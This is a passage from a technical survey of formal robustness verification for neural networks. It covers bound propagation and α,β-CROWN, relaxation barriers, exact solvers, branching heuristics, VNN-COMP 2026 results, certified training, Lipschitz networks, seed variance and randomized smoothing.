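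The bound is valid for any β of at least 0 and any slope α between 0 and 1, so a program can tune both together by gradient ascent, as the verifier α,β-CROWN does. Earlier verifiers often solved a linear program for each case, which is slow. With α,β-CROWN, bounding a case takes only matrix multiplications, and a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases together. In the small network, the best β is 0 because the worst point of each case already satisfies the conditions of the split.

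### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Splitting takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for bounds tight enough to avoid it. Relaxation replaces an exact nonlinear condition with a looser one that is easier to optimise over. The tightest relaxation of a single ReLU requires the output h to be at least 0, at least z, and no higher than the upper line. These three conditions enclose a triangle on a graph. A linear program can apply the triangles for all the ReLUs together and find the smallest margin they allow.

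Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that a family of verifiers that relax one neuron at a time cannot give a better bound than this linear program. The family includes CROWN, Fast-Lin, the zonotope methods and several methods that looked quite different because they work with the dual of the problem.

The small network shows the barrier at the input (1, 0), where both neurons receive 1 and should output 1. The upper line at z = 1 is 1.5, so the triangles allow both outputs to be 1.5, which gives a margin of −0.5. No method that treats the two neurons separately can rule this out, whatever lines it chooses.

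To find out whether the ceiling matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the full linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained to classify MNIST digits under attack. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, an attack fooled it on 15.9% of test images. A fast bounding method could not rule out errors on 71.3%. The best possible triangle relaxation reduced that to 61.6%, and an exact solver with an hour per image reduced it to 34.4%. Most of the gap between the fast method and the exact solver was therefore due to the triangle relaxation itself, and choosing better lines would not have closed it.

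The gap depended heavily on training and was much smaller for networks already trained with such bounds. For one of these networks, at the same radius, the triangle relaxation could not rule out errors on 17.2% of images, while the exact figure was 14.5%.

### Relaxing neurons together

Adding conditions that involve several neurons is one way past the barrier. In the small network, the outputs h1 and h2 always satisfy h1 + h2 ≤ 2. With that condition added, the limit becomes 0.5 and no split is needed.

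The k-ReLU method finds such conditions by computing the smallest convex shape around the joint outputs of up to k unstable neurons. According to *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021), it certified 506 regions on one network, while RefineZono, which relaxes neurons one at a time, certified 316. The computation needed to find the exact shape grows very quickly with k. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) approximates the shape instead, so its verifier can handle up to a hundred times as many groups of neurons. These groups overlap and usually contain three to five neurons each. PRIMA verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks and up to 34% more on tanh networks. It also verified a driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes.

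*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still handling one neuron at a time. The triangle bounds a neuron's output using only z, which is a sum of several inputs, while the paper's method also uses the limits on each input. In the small network, x1 is at most 1, so the first neuron's output, ReLU(x1 + x2), can't exceed 1 + x2, and the second neuron's output can't exceed 1 − x2. These limits add up to 2, so the margin is again at least 0.5. Neither approach is guaranteed to give the exact answer on harder networks.

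Semidefinite relaxation works with products of neurons. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) start from the fact that h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to the conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The third condition contains products, which a linear program cannot handle, so they build a table of the products of every pair of quantities in the network and treat each entry as a variable. They require the table to be positive semidefinite, which means that the square of any weighted sum of the quantities, calculated from the table, must not be negative. Tables of actual products always satisfy this, but so do some tables that no input produces, so the result is still a relaxation.

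Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the gain with the same two neurons, ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2). For the square of radius 1, their conditions limit the sum of the outputs to 1 + √2, or about 2.41, while the triangles allow 3. The margin is then at least 0.086, which is enough for a proof.

The limits scale with the size of the square, so each method has a largest radius that it can prove for the small network:

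| Method | Limit on the margin at radius 1 | Proves ℓ∞ radii below |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| A straight line for each neuron | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 0.086 | 1.035 |
| The joint condition h1 + h2 ≤ 2r, or case splits | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Raghunathan and colleagues certified an error of at most 18% at radius 0.1 on a four-layer MNIST network trained to resist attacks. The linear relaxation they compared with certified none of the images. An actual attack succeeded on 9% of them. But their method took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear relaxation, and the matrix it optimizes grows with the square of the number of neurons.

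*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) tightens the semidefinite relaxation further by writing each neuron in terms of two quantities, h and h − z, that are never negative. Their products can't be negative either, so every entry in the table of these products must be at least 0. Adding this requirement gives the doubly non-negative relaxation. In the paper's redrawing of the two-neuron example, the requirement strictly shrinks the set of outputs that the semidefinite relaxation allows. In tests on random networks with two inputs, the new relaxation gave the exact minimum in all but two instances.

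A faster version of the method replaces the large table with a much smaller factor and searches for the best factor directly. That search can stop at a local optimum, which is a valid lower bound only if a separate calculation certifies that it is the global optimum. This calculation is still as large as the original problem, so the complete proof is not yet fast. It is also unknown whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on large, trained networks.

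No scheme of this kind can remove the need for splitting entirely. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that joint relaxations also fail on some networks, even if they bound all the neurons in a layer together as tightly as a convex relaxation can. In their example, the first layer maps a square of inputs to a small triangle with two long spikes, one along each axis. The tips of the spikes are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex shape that contains both tips must also contain the point halfway between them, (1, 1), although no input maps to it. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is 0 at that point but at least 1 everywhere in the real set. Mao and colleagues showed that this kind of error can be arbitrarily large. Dividing the inputs into suitable pieces first removes the error, as does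 rewriting the network with extra neurons that leave its function unchanged.

### Exact solvers

The first well-known exact verifiers adapted existing solvers for logic and optimisation. *Reluplex* (2017) extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, to problems with ReLU conditions. It is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once.

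For the small network, the question is whether some input in the square gives h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5. Reluplex first drops the requirement that each neuron's output equal the ReLU of its input, and looks for values that satisfy the other constraints. It might pick x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, so that both neurons receive 1, and set both outputs to 1.25. This violates the dropped requirement, because ReLU(1) is 1. The solver then repairs one neuron at a time. Setting h1 to 1 forces h2 up to at least 1.5, so h2 needs a repair too. If the repairs keep failing, the solver splits the first neuron into its off and on cases. With that neuron off, h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 2, so the sum cannot reach 2.5. With it on, the solver has to split the second neuron as well, and the simplex method shows that both resulting cases are impossible. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many neurons never need a split, which makes the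 approach practical. Even so, Salman and colleagues report that Reluplex could take several hours to find the exact radius around one input of a network with 300 neurons.

Marabou and NeuralSAT, two current verifiers, continue this line of work. Marabou adds up the amounts by which all the neurons are inconsistent and tries to minimise the total. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from solvers for pure logic. When it finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it.

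Mixed-integer programming takes a different route to the same search. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and industry has developed fast solvers for it over decades. Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake used this approach to verify image classifiers. It gives each unstable neuron a switch d, which is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on, and encodes ReLU as

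h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l(1 − d).

If d is 0, the first and third conditions force h to be 0. If d is 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. The solver first allows d to be any fraction between 0 and 1. In the small network, when a neuron receives 1, the largest output this allows is 1.5, at d = 0.75, which matches the upper line. In general, allowing fractions gives exactly the triangle relaxation. The solver then sets the switches to 0 or 1 one by one, which amounts to splitting neurons.

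The encoding depends on the bounds l and u, and tighter bounds leave fewer neurons that need a switch. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the speed of Tjeng's method to careful work to tighten these bounds. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks and gets the bounds from its own bound propagation.

### Why the problem is hard

As Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount, *Reluplex* also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by a reduction from 3-SAT. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, such as "p or not q or r". No known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

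A simplified version of the reduction turns the clauses into a network. Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), so the region is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5. For the clause above, the network computes ReLU(1 − (p + (1 − q) + r)). When every input is either 0 or 1, this term is 0 if the clause is satisfied and 1 if it isn't. To penalise inputs in between, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. The margin is the sum of all these terms.

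No term is negative, so the margin is zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. The network is therefore robust exactly when the clauses cannot all be satisfied. A verifier that always gave a definite answer quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly, even if it only worked on networks with one hidden layer.

Each unstable neuron can be off or on, so k of them can produce up to 2^k combinations, or about a billion for 30 neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues looked at two MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons each. Around a typical input, about 20% of the neurons were unstable in the network trained with linear bounds, compared with about 75% in the other. The first network therefore had roughly 100 unstable neurons and up to 2^100 combinations, while the second had roughly 375 and up to 2^375.

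These are worst-case figures, and branch and bound rarely has to check every combination. In the small network, a single bound covered both combinations in which the first neuron is off, so the proof had three final cases instead of four. A good bound near the start of the search can rule out an enormous number of cases at once, so work on relaxations and work on splitting depend on each other.

### Which neuron to split first

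The two neurons in the small network are interchangeable, but in a large network, splitting an unhelpful neuron produces two problems that are each about as hard as the original, so the verifier has to do the remaining work twice.

Most verifiers score each unstable neuron by quickly estimating how much splitting it would improve the bound, usually with BaBSR. Filtered smart branching, the standard choice in α,β-CROWN, uses the BaBSR scores to shortlist neurons, then tries splitting each one and compares the results.

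Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, try two successive splits for each candidate neuron before choosing one. They do this for the first few decisions, where a mistake does the most harm. Their method ranks neurons higher if splitting them makes progress in both cases. In the version for Marabou, a split that settles *a* other neurons in one case and *b* in the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Settling nine neurons in one case and one in the other scores 0.8, while settling five in each scores 2.3.

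Lookahead helped more on some benchmarks than on others. On a set of 235 problems whose regions are defined by patterns of active neurons, it raised the number Marabou solved from 30 to 47 with BaBSR as the usual score, though other settings of the method solved as few as 36. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, Marabou solved no more problems with BaBSR, but with a different score, lookahead raised the number solved from 82 to 94 out of 120. The number of MNIST problems solved changed little and fell slightly on some networks. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved two more problems out of 1,072 and cut the average time by 15% to 24% on the provable problems that needed splitting. Looking ahead takes time, so it slows down easy problems. One easy problem went from 0.2 seconds to 2.5, while a hard one dropped from 538 seconds to 66.

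Trial splits can also yield facts that hold in general. If a neuron is on in both cases of another split, it is on everywhere in the region, so the verifier never has to split it. Davis and Wu (2026) build on this idea in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, and report that their method let Marabou and α,β-CROWN prove up to 34% more problems.

Ren and colleagues found that the bound on the margin nearly always improves with each split, so a verifier can split several neurons in one step and backtrack only if it has split more than necessary. This reduced average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems.

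### From an attack to a proof or a timeout

A practitioner should begin with an attack, which takes seconds and shows the region is unsafe if it finds a counterexample. If it finds none, the next step is to try bounds that are quick to compute, which settle the easy cases without any splits. Branch and bound should come last, with a time limit. Davis and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN as working in this order. The NNV team describes a similar order for its own verifier in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. NNV first tries a fixed number of sample inputs, then a loose approximation, then a tighter one, and finally an exact analysis if time allows.

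An attack that fails to find a counterexample is still useful, because the lowest margin it finds is an upper limit on the true minimum. In the small network, the lowest margin that any attack can find is 0.5 and the straight-line limit is −0.5, so the true minimum lies between them. The lower limit rises as branch and bound proceeds. The worst limit among the unfinished cases is a sound limit for the part of the region that is still open, and the finished cases are already proved. If the run ends in "unknown", the two limits help show whether more time would be useful. Limits of −0.01 and 0.4 suggest that a longer run may finish the proof, while limits of −50 and 0.4 suggest that the bounds are far too loose for this network and that more time is unlikely to help.

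When a method can't prove the requested region safe, it may still prove a smaller one safe, which gives the user a weaker guarantee. For the small network, straight-line bounds return "unknown" at radius 1 but prove safety at every radius below 0.83. Salman and colleagues found the largest radius each method could certify by using binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of candidate radii.

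Across many inputs, "unknown" results also give a little information about the network. Raghunathan and colleagues attacked the images their method had failed to certify and recorded the smallest margin the attack reached on each. The average was 1.2, compared with 4.5 for the certified images, and they suspected that stronger attacks would break some of the uncertified ones. Each "unknown" input remains undecided, though, and certified accuracy must count it as uncertified, as it must when the verifier crashes or runs out of time.

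## How much current verifiers can settle, and training networks to be verifiable

VNN-COMP, the yearly verifier competition, gives the broadest picture of what current tools can settle. In its seventh edition, held in July 2026, Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks containing 3,373 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which may total up to six hours per benchmark. A verifier gets 20 seconds for each problem in safeNLP (the benchmark of reworded sentences), just under two minutes for an ACAS Xu aircraft network, and about 20 minutes on average for VGG16 (a large image classifier).

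Each team chose one of three types of rented machine that cost about the same. One had 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor, and the other two each had a graphics processor and fewer cores.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for "unknown", a crash or a timeout. A wrong answer loses 150 points, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than about 94% of the time. Speed earns no extra points. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total.

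| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1st) | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck (2nd) | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT (3rd) | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT (4th) | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, settled about 94% of the problems. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered as a baseline. It runs an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and returns "unknown" if those fail. It never splits a case, and it ran without a graphics processor. It still solved 46% of the problems. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so most of what the sophisticated tools add is on the proof side.

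Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, using mostly the Opus 4.8 model. They call it "vibe-coded", which means that the AI model wrote the code from their instructions. It reached 97% of the winner's score, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers for it. They also worked on nnenum, an older verifier that entered fewer benchmarks, ran without a graphics processor and came eleventh with 489.3 points.

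Most of Vibecheck's techniques were already known, such as zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and tuned slopes for ReLU bounds. Its makers describe only the branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". The result is good evidence that AI can now engineer a leading verifier under expert direction, but weaker evidence that it can invent better bounds, the focus of much of the research on α,β-CROWN.

### What the scores leave out

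A score of 2,344 out of 2,400 means that α,β-CROWN was the best tool, or close to it, on almost every benchmark, not that verifiers have nearly solved the benchmarks. The count of 3,373 solved problems has a different weakness, because 1,080 of them come from safeNLP alone. The safeNLP networks have only about 4,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the proofs do not cover the language model that turns sentences into the networks' inputs. The verifier Bright solved more problems than NNV, 2,048 against 1,991, but scored lower because it entered fewer benchmarks.

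The competitors also vote on the benchmarks, and a benchmark needs votes from at least half of them to enter the regular track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, one of them with outside collaborators. Teams see the benchmarks before they submit their tools, and they supply their own settings. NeuralSAT's developers do no tuning, which they say sets it apart from many other tools. An engineer using one of these verifiers on a new network will probably need to tune the verifier or accept worse results than the table suggests.

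Many benchmarks are filtered samples. For the vision transformers, image classifiers that use the same attention mechanism as language models, the proposers dropped every image on which a long attack found a counterexample and every image that fast bounds could easily verify. They then drew 100 images per network from the rest. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they removed the images that CROWN could verify but kept some with known counterexamples. Solving half of such a benchmark means solving half of the difficult cases, so the score doesn't estimate the share of ordinary photographs on which the network is robust. The competition also includes 100 random logic formulas written as networks, which are useful for testing solvers but correspond to no application.

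Network size is also a misleading guide to what verifiers can handle. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, but the 18 properties to be verified for it range from ones that allow changes to a single pixel to ones that allow changes to all 150,528 input numbers. When only a few inputs can change, most of the network's early calculations barely vary. One benchmark has networks of up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and most of their weights are zero.

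The vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and all 3,072 input numbers can change. They had to be cut down to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and one standard component had to be replaced with a simpler one. Even at a radius of 1/255, they are among the hardest networks to verify, and they classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. How hard a network is to verify depends on the number of inputs that can change, the radius, the kinds of operation and how the network was trained.

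### Training a network so that its bounds stay tight

Ordinary training rewards a network for high margins on the training images and ignores the regions around them. It therefore doesn't discourage weights that make the bounds widen quickly, or unstable neurons, which can be either off or on within a region. The ReluSplitter benchmark isolated the effect of unstable neurons by rewriting networks from old competition problems to compute exactly the same function with more of them, which made the properties harder to verify.

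The small network from the previous section shows how training can make a network easier to verify. Its hidden neurons receive x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and its margin is 2.5 minus the sum of their outputs. Suppose training can adjust the weight on x2, so the neurons receive x1 + w·x2 and x1 − w·x2. For every w between 0 and 1, the true smallest margin over the square of radius 1 is still 0.5. The interval limit is 0.5 − 2w, which rises from −1.5 at w = 1 to 0.5 at w = 0. Below w = 0.25, intervals alone prove the region safe, although the network has become no more robust.

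At w = 0 the proof is easier, but the network ignores x2 and so loses accuracy if x2 carried information about the right label.

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the network does worse. With two classes the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. For the original small network it can be computed at three places:

- At the centre the margin is 2.5 and the loss is 0.08. Ordinary training minimises this.
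- At the worst point in the square the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. Adversarial training runs an attack to look for this point and minimises the loss there, but the attack may miss it.
- The interval limit of −1.5 gives a loss of 1.70. Interval-bound training minimises this, and it can never be lower than the true worst-case loss.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) training is a form of certified training, which aims to make networks provably robust. The intervals are very wide early in training, so training starts with a radius of zero and increases it gradually. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, the original 2019 version needed hundreds of passes through the data for this step. Later versions are faster because they start from better-chosen weights and penalise wide intervals directly.

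Using only the interval loss tends to cost a lot of accuracy, so newer methods mix in an attack. MTL-IBP minimises

α × (interval loss) + (1 − α) × (attack loss),

where α is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. At α = 0.5 the small network's loss would be 1.09. A method called SABR uses an attack to find a bad point, then computes intervals over a small box around that point instead of the whole region. Neither loss is a sound bound on the worst case. This doesn't matter during training, because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

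Interval arithmetic gives the loosest bounds of any common method, but training with it currently produces the networks with the best certified accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations. During training, the tightness of a bound evidently matters less than how easily gradient descent can improve it.

### Certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii

Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP for another of the 2026 benchmarks, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report the results. CNN-7 is a standard seven-layer design, and Tiny ImageNet is a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

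| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

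Ordinarily trained networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so training a network to be verifiable greatly reduces its accuracy, even at a radius of 2/255. At 8/255, the network mislabels more than 40% of unaltered photographs.

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out, using more than 800 hours of computation. Certified accuracy counts these images as failures, which can change how networks compare. If every image that timed out at 2/255 were in fact robust, the wide network's robust accuracy would be 74.61% and the standard network's would be 72.62%. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but nobody knows which of the two is more robust.

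At 8/255, the main obstacle is the network rather than the verifier. The standard network classifies 57.19% of the images correctly and the verifier certifies 35.49%. Timeouts account for only 1.34 points of the 21.7-point gap. The property is false for the rest, about 20% of all images, so even a perfect verifier could not certify them, and progress there requires better networks.

Published comparisons of training methods can be hard to trust, partly because every method has settings that trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy. Most papers report a single combination of settings, so a method can look better just because it was tuned more carefully or for a different balance. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* describes an attempt to remove this effect. An automatic search tried 300 combinations per benchmark, using fast bounds to estimate certified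 accuracy. α,β-CROWN then verified representatives of the best combinations, those that no other combination beat on one kind of accuracy without doing worse on the other.

The search found much better settings for some older and some newer methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP, which adds straight-line bounds to intervals, had 71.52% standard and 53.97% certified accuracy as originally published. The search raised these to 76.78% and 59.86%. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, it raised the newer SABR's standard accuracy from 28.85% to 40.61% and its certified accuracy from 20.46% to 28.86%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain IBP reached 35.35% certified accuracy and the much newer MTL-IBP reached 35.27%, although MTL-IBP was about three points ahead in standard accuracy. Years of new methods have hardly improved certified accuracy at that radius, but they have improved it at smaller radii. On Tiny ImageNet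 at 1/255, MTL-IBP certified 30.67% of images, compared with 21.60% for IBP.

Published certified accuracies overstate how many new images a network would be certified on, although the proof for each individual image is still valid. Researchers in this area commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test images, and the study's main experiments do the same so that the numbers are comparable. A second search on CIFAR-10 used a fifth of the training images to choose the settings instead. The resulting networks gave worse trade-offs on the test set for every method at 2/255, and almost always at 8/255.

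Long time limits mattered little for comparing methods. Cutting the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100 left the set of best trade-offs unchanged and reduced the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. The study recommends training networks that are quick to verify rather than running verifiers longer to get a few extra proofs. This seems right for research comparisons, but someone who needs an answer about one particular input may still want the longer run.

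### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Even after interval-bound training, a verifier has to analyse each new input. Another kind of network avoids this work by having a known limit on how fast its scores can change anywhere. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if

|g(x′) − g(x)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′.

Let g be the score of the predicted class minus the score of one other class, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of g. If the input x moves by at most r, then g falls by at most L·r, so it stays positive as long as r is less than g(x)/L. The smallest such ratio across all the other classes is a certified radius.

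Designers often know only a Lipschitz constant K for the whole list of scores, measured in ℓ2 distance. If the list moves by a distance d, the difference between two scores can change by at most √2·d, which happens when one rises by d/√2 and the other falls by the same amount. The difference therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2·K, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2·K. This is the central theorem of the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). With K = 1, a score of 3.0 for panda and 2.0 for the runner-up gives a radius of about 0.71. The calculation needs one run of the network and no sampling.

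For the small network with w = 1, the margin falls fastest when both neurons are on, by 2 for each unit of x1. The margin's Lipschitz constant is therefore 2. The margin at the centre is 2.5, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 2.5/2 = 1.25, which equals the true radius.

Large networks rarely give such a good result. The usual way to get a Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of the layers, and the product can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first of its two inputs and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs would give a bound of about a million, and a certified radius about a million times too small.

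Orthogonal matrices avoid this waste. They rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length, so each has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any product of them. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain such layers. A designer can add a penalty to the loss for matrices that are not orthogonal, but this makes them only approximately orthogonal. A designer can also use a formula that converts any matrix into an orthogonal one every time the network runs during training, or a training algorithm that moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

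The loss must also increase the network's margins, because a network with a small Lipschitz constant but tiny margins would still get tiny certificates. For example, the loss can penalise any margin below √2·K·ε, where ε is the radius the designer wants to certify. The approach also excludes some popular designs, such as attention. Attention multiplies parts of its input together, so its output can change at an unlimited rate. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

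In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the orthogonal-matrix design up to two billion parameters. At each training step, their algorithm multiplies a matrix by a small rotation. Computing that rotation exactly is slow, so when the step is small they approximate it with the first few terms of a series. They remove the accumulated error after each pass through the data.

LipNeXt also had to replace convolution, which combines each pixel with its neighbours. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with the picture's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the picture and possibly changes its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and leaves the mixing to the orthogonal matrices.

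On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the two-billion-parameter design reached 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A separately trained network of the same design reached 41.0% and 22.4% at radius 1, so no single model has both sets of guarantees. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the same comparison reached 14.2% certified accuracy at radius 1. The lead was smaller at 36/255, where BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 37.6%, or 40.7% with synthetic images added to its training data. The larger network beat that stronger version by only half a point, with more than twenty times as many parameters.

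Scaling up networks improves certified accuracy, but slowly. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, making a 32-layer network four times wider raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% but required about sixteen times as many parameters. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width added less than a percentage point.

These radii are small. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 levels out of 255, or every value to change by about a tenth of a level. A radius of 1 allows every value to change by about two thirds of a level.

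ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results are usually hard to compare, but on CIFAR-10 a rough comparison is possible. For a 32-by-32 photograph, the ℓ∞ box of radius 2/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 111/255. The largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 certifies 55.8% of images at 108/255, so its certificates would cover the box for at most that share. Kaulen's best MTL-IBP network certifies 66.04%. However, the LipNeXt network has a standard accuracy of 92.7%, compared with 83.54%, and needs no branch and bound. It also has 512 million parameters and used synthetic training images, so the difference is not due to the Lipschitz design alone.

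### How much depends on the training run

A number called the random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training images, so two networks that differ only in their seed end up with different weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much the seed changes certified robustness. They trained ten small networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and ten on a NASA set of Mars photographs, where the task is to detect frost. They stopped training when test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST and 84% on the Mars set. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

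The MNIST networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.057 percentage points. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, but the certified share had a standard deviation of 28.9 points between seeds, and the best and worst seeds were about 83 points apart. For the Mars networks, the standard deviation of the certified share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

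Le and Cao compared these figures with the largest improvements that 11 papers on certified robustness had claimed, none of which reported a confidence interval. The improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, including LipNeXt's 8-point gain on ImageNet. All are smaller than the largest standard deviation on either set of images, and Le and Cao conclude that such results are probably unconvincing.

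That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Le and Cao used ordinary training, with no robustness term in the loss, while the papers they criticise study methods designed to produce certifiable models. For certified training, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 points across three seeds per configuration. Three seeds are few, but the difference from Le and Cao's result is very large.

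The choice of radius also magnifies the effect. On MNIST, the average share of certified images falls from 81.6% at radius 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. In that range, a network whose certificates reach 0.001 further than another's can score about 30 percentage points higher. Networks from certified training don't show this drop at these radii, since they certify about 94% of MNIST images even at radius 0.3.

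The Mars result is weaker, because chance alone can produce a standard deviation of nearly 5 points with only 100 images. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii.

Even so, the experiment should worry anyone who verifies ordinarily trained networks, because good accuracy gives almost no indication of how many inputs a verifier will certify. Le and Cao object to training ten networks and keeping the one with the most certificates, because this tunes the seed on the test images. They split their 100 images in half and checked whether the seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST they did, with correlations of at least 0.966, but on the Mars images the correlation was as low as 0.311.

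A team that wants to deploy a single network can still keep the best of the ten, since each proof holds for that network's weights regardless of how the team chose the network. To estimate how often the network will be certifiable in use, the team needs images it didn't use to choose the network.

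## Certifying with random noise

Randomized smoothing only needs the model to take an input and return a label. It doesn't have to bound every operation inside the network, as an exact verifier does, or use specially designed layers, as a Lipschitz network does. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that smoothing makes changes only before the input layer and after the output layer, so it suits almost any architecture. However, the guarantee covers a majority vote over the model's labels for noisy copies of the input, not the model itself.

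### From a vote to a radius

Take a base classifier f and an input x. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise to x, which means that each number in x moves by an independent random amount from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

g(x) = the label c with the largest probability P(f(x + noise) = c).

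Let pA be the probability of the winning label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g keeps its label at every input closer to x, in ℓ2 distance, than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(1) is about 0.841, so Φ⁻¹(0.841) is about 1. The theorem assumes nothing about f. It also holds if a lower bound replaces pA and an upper bound replaces pB, which matters because nobody can compute pA and pB exactly for a large network.

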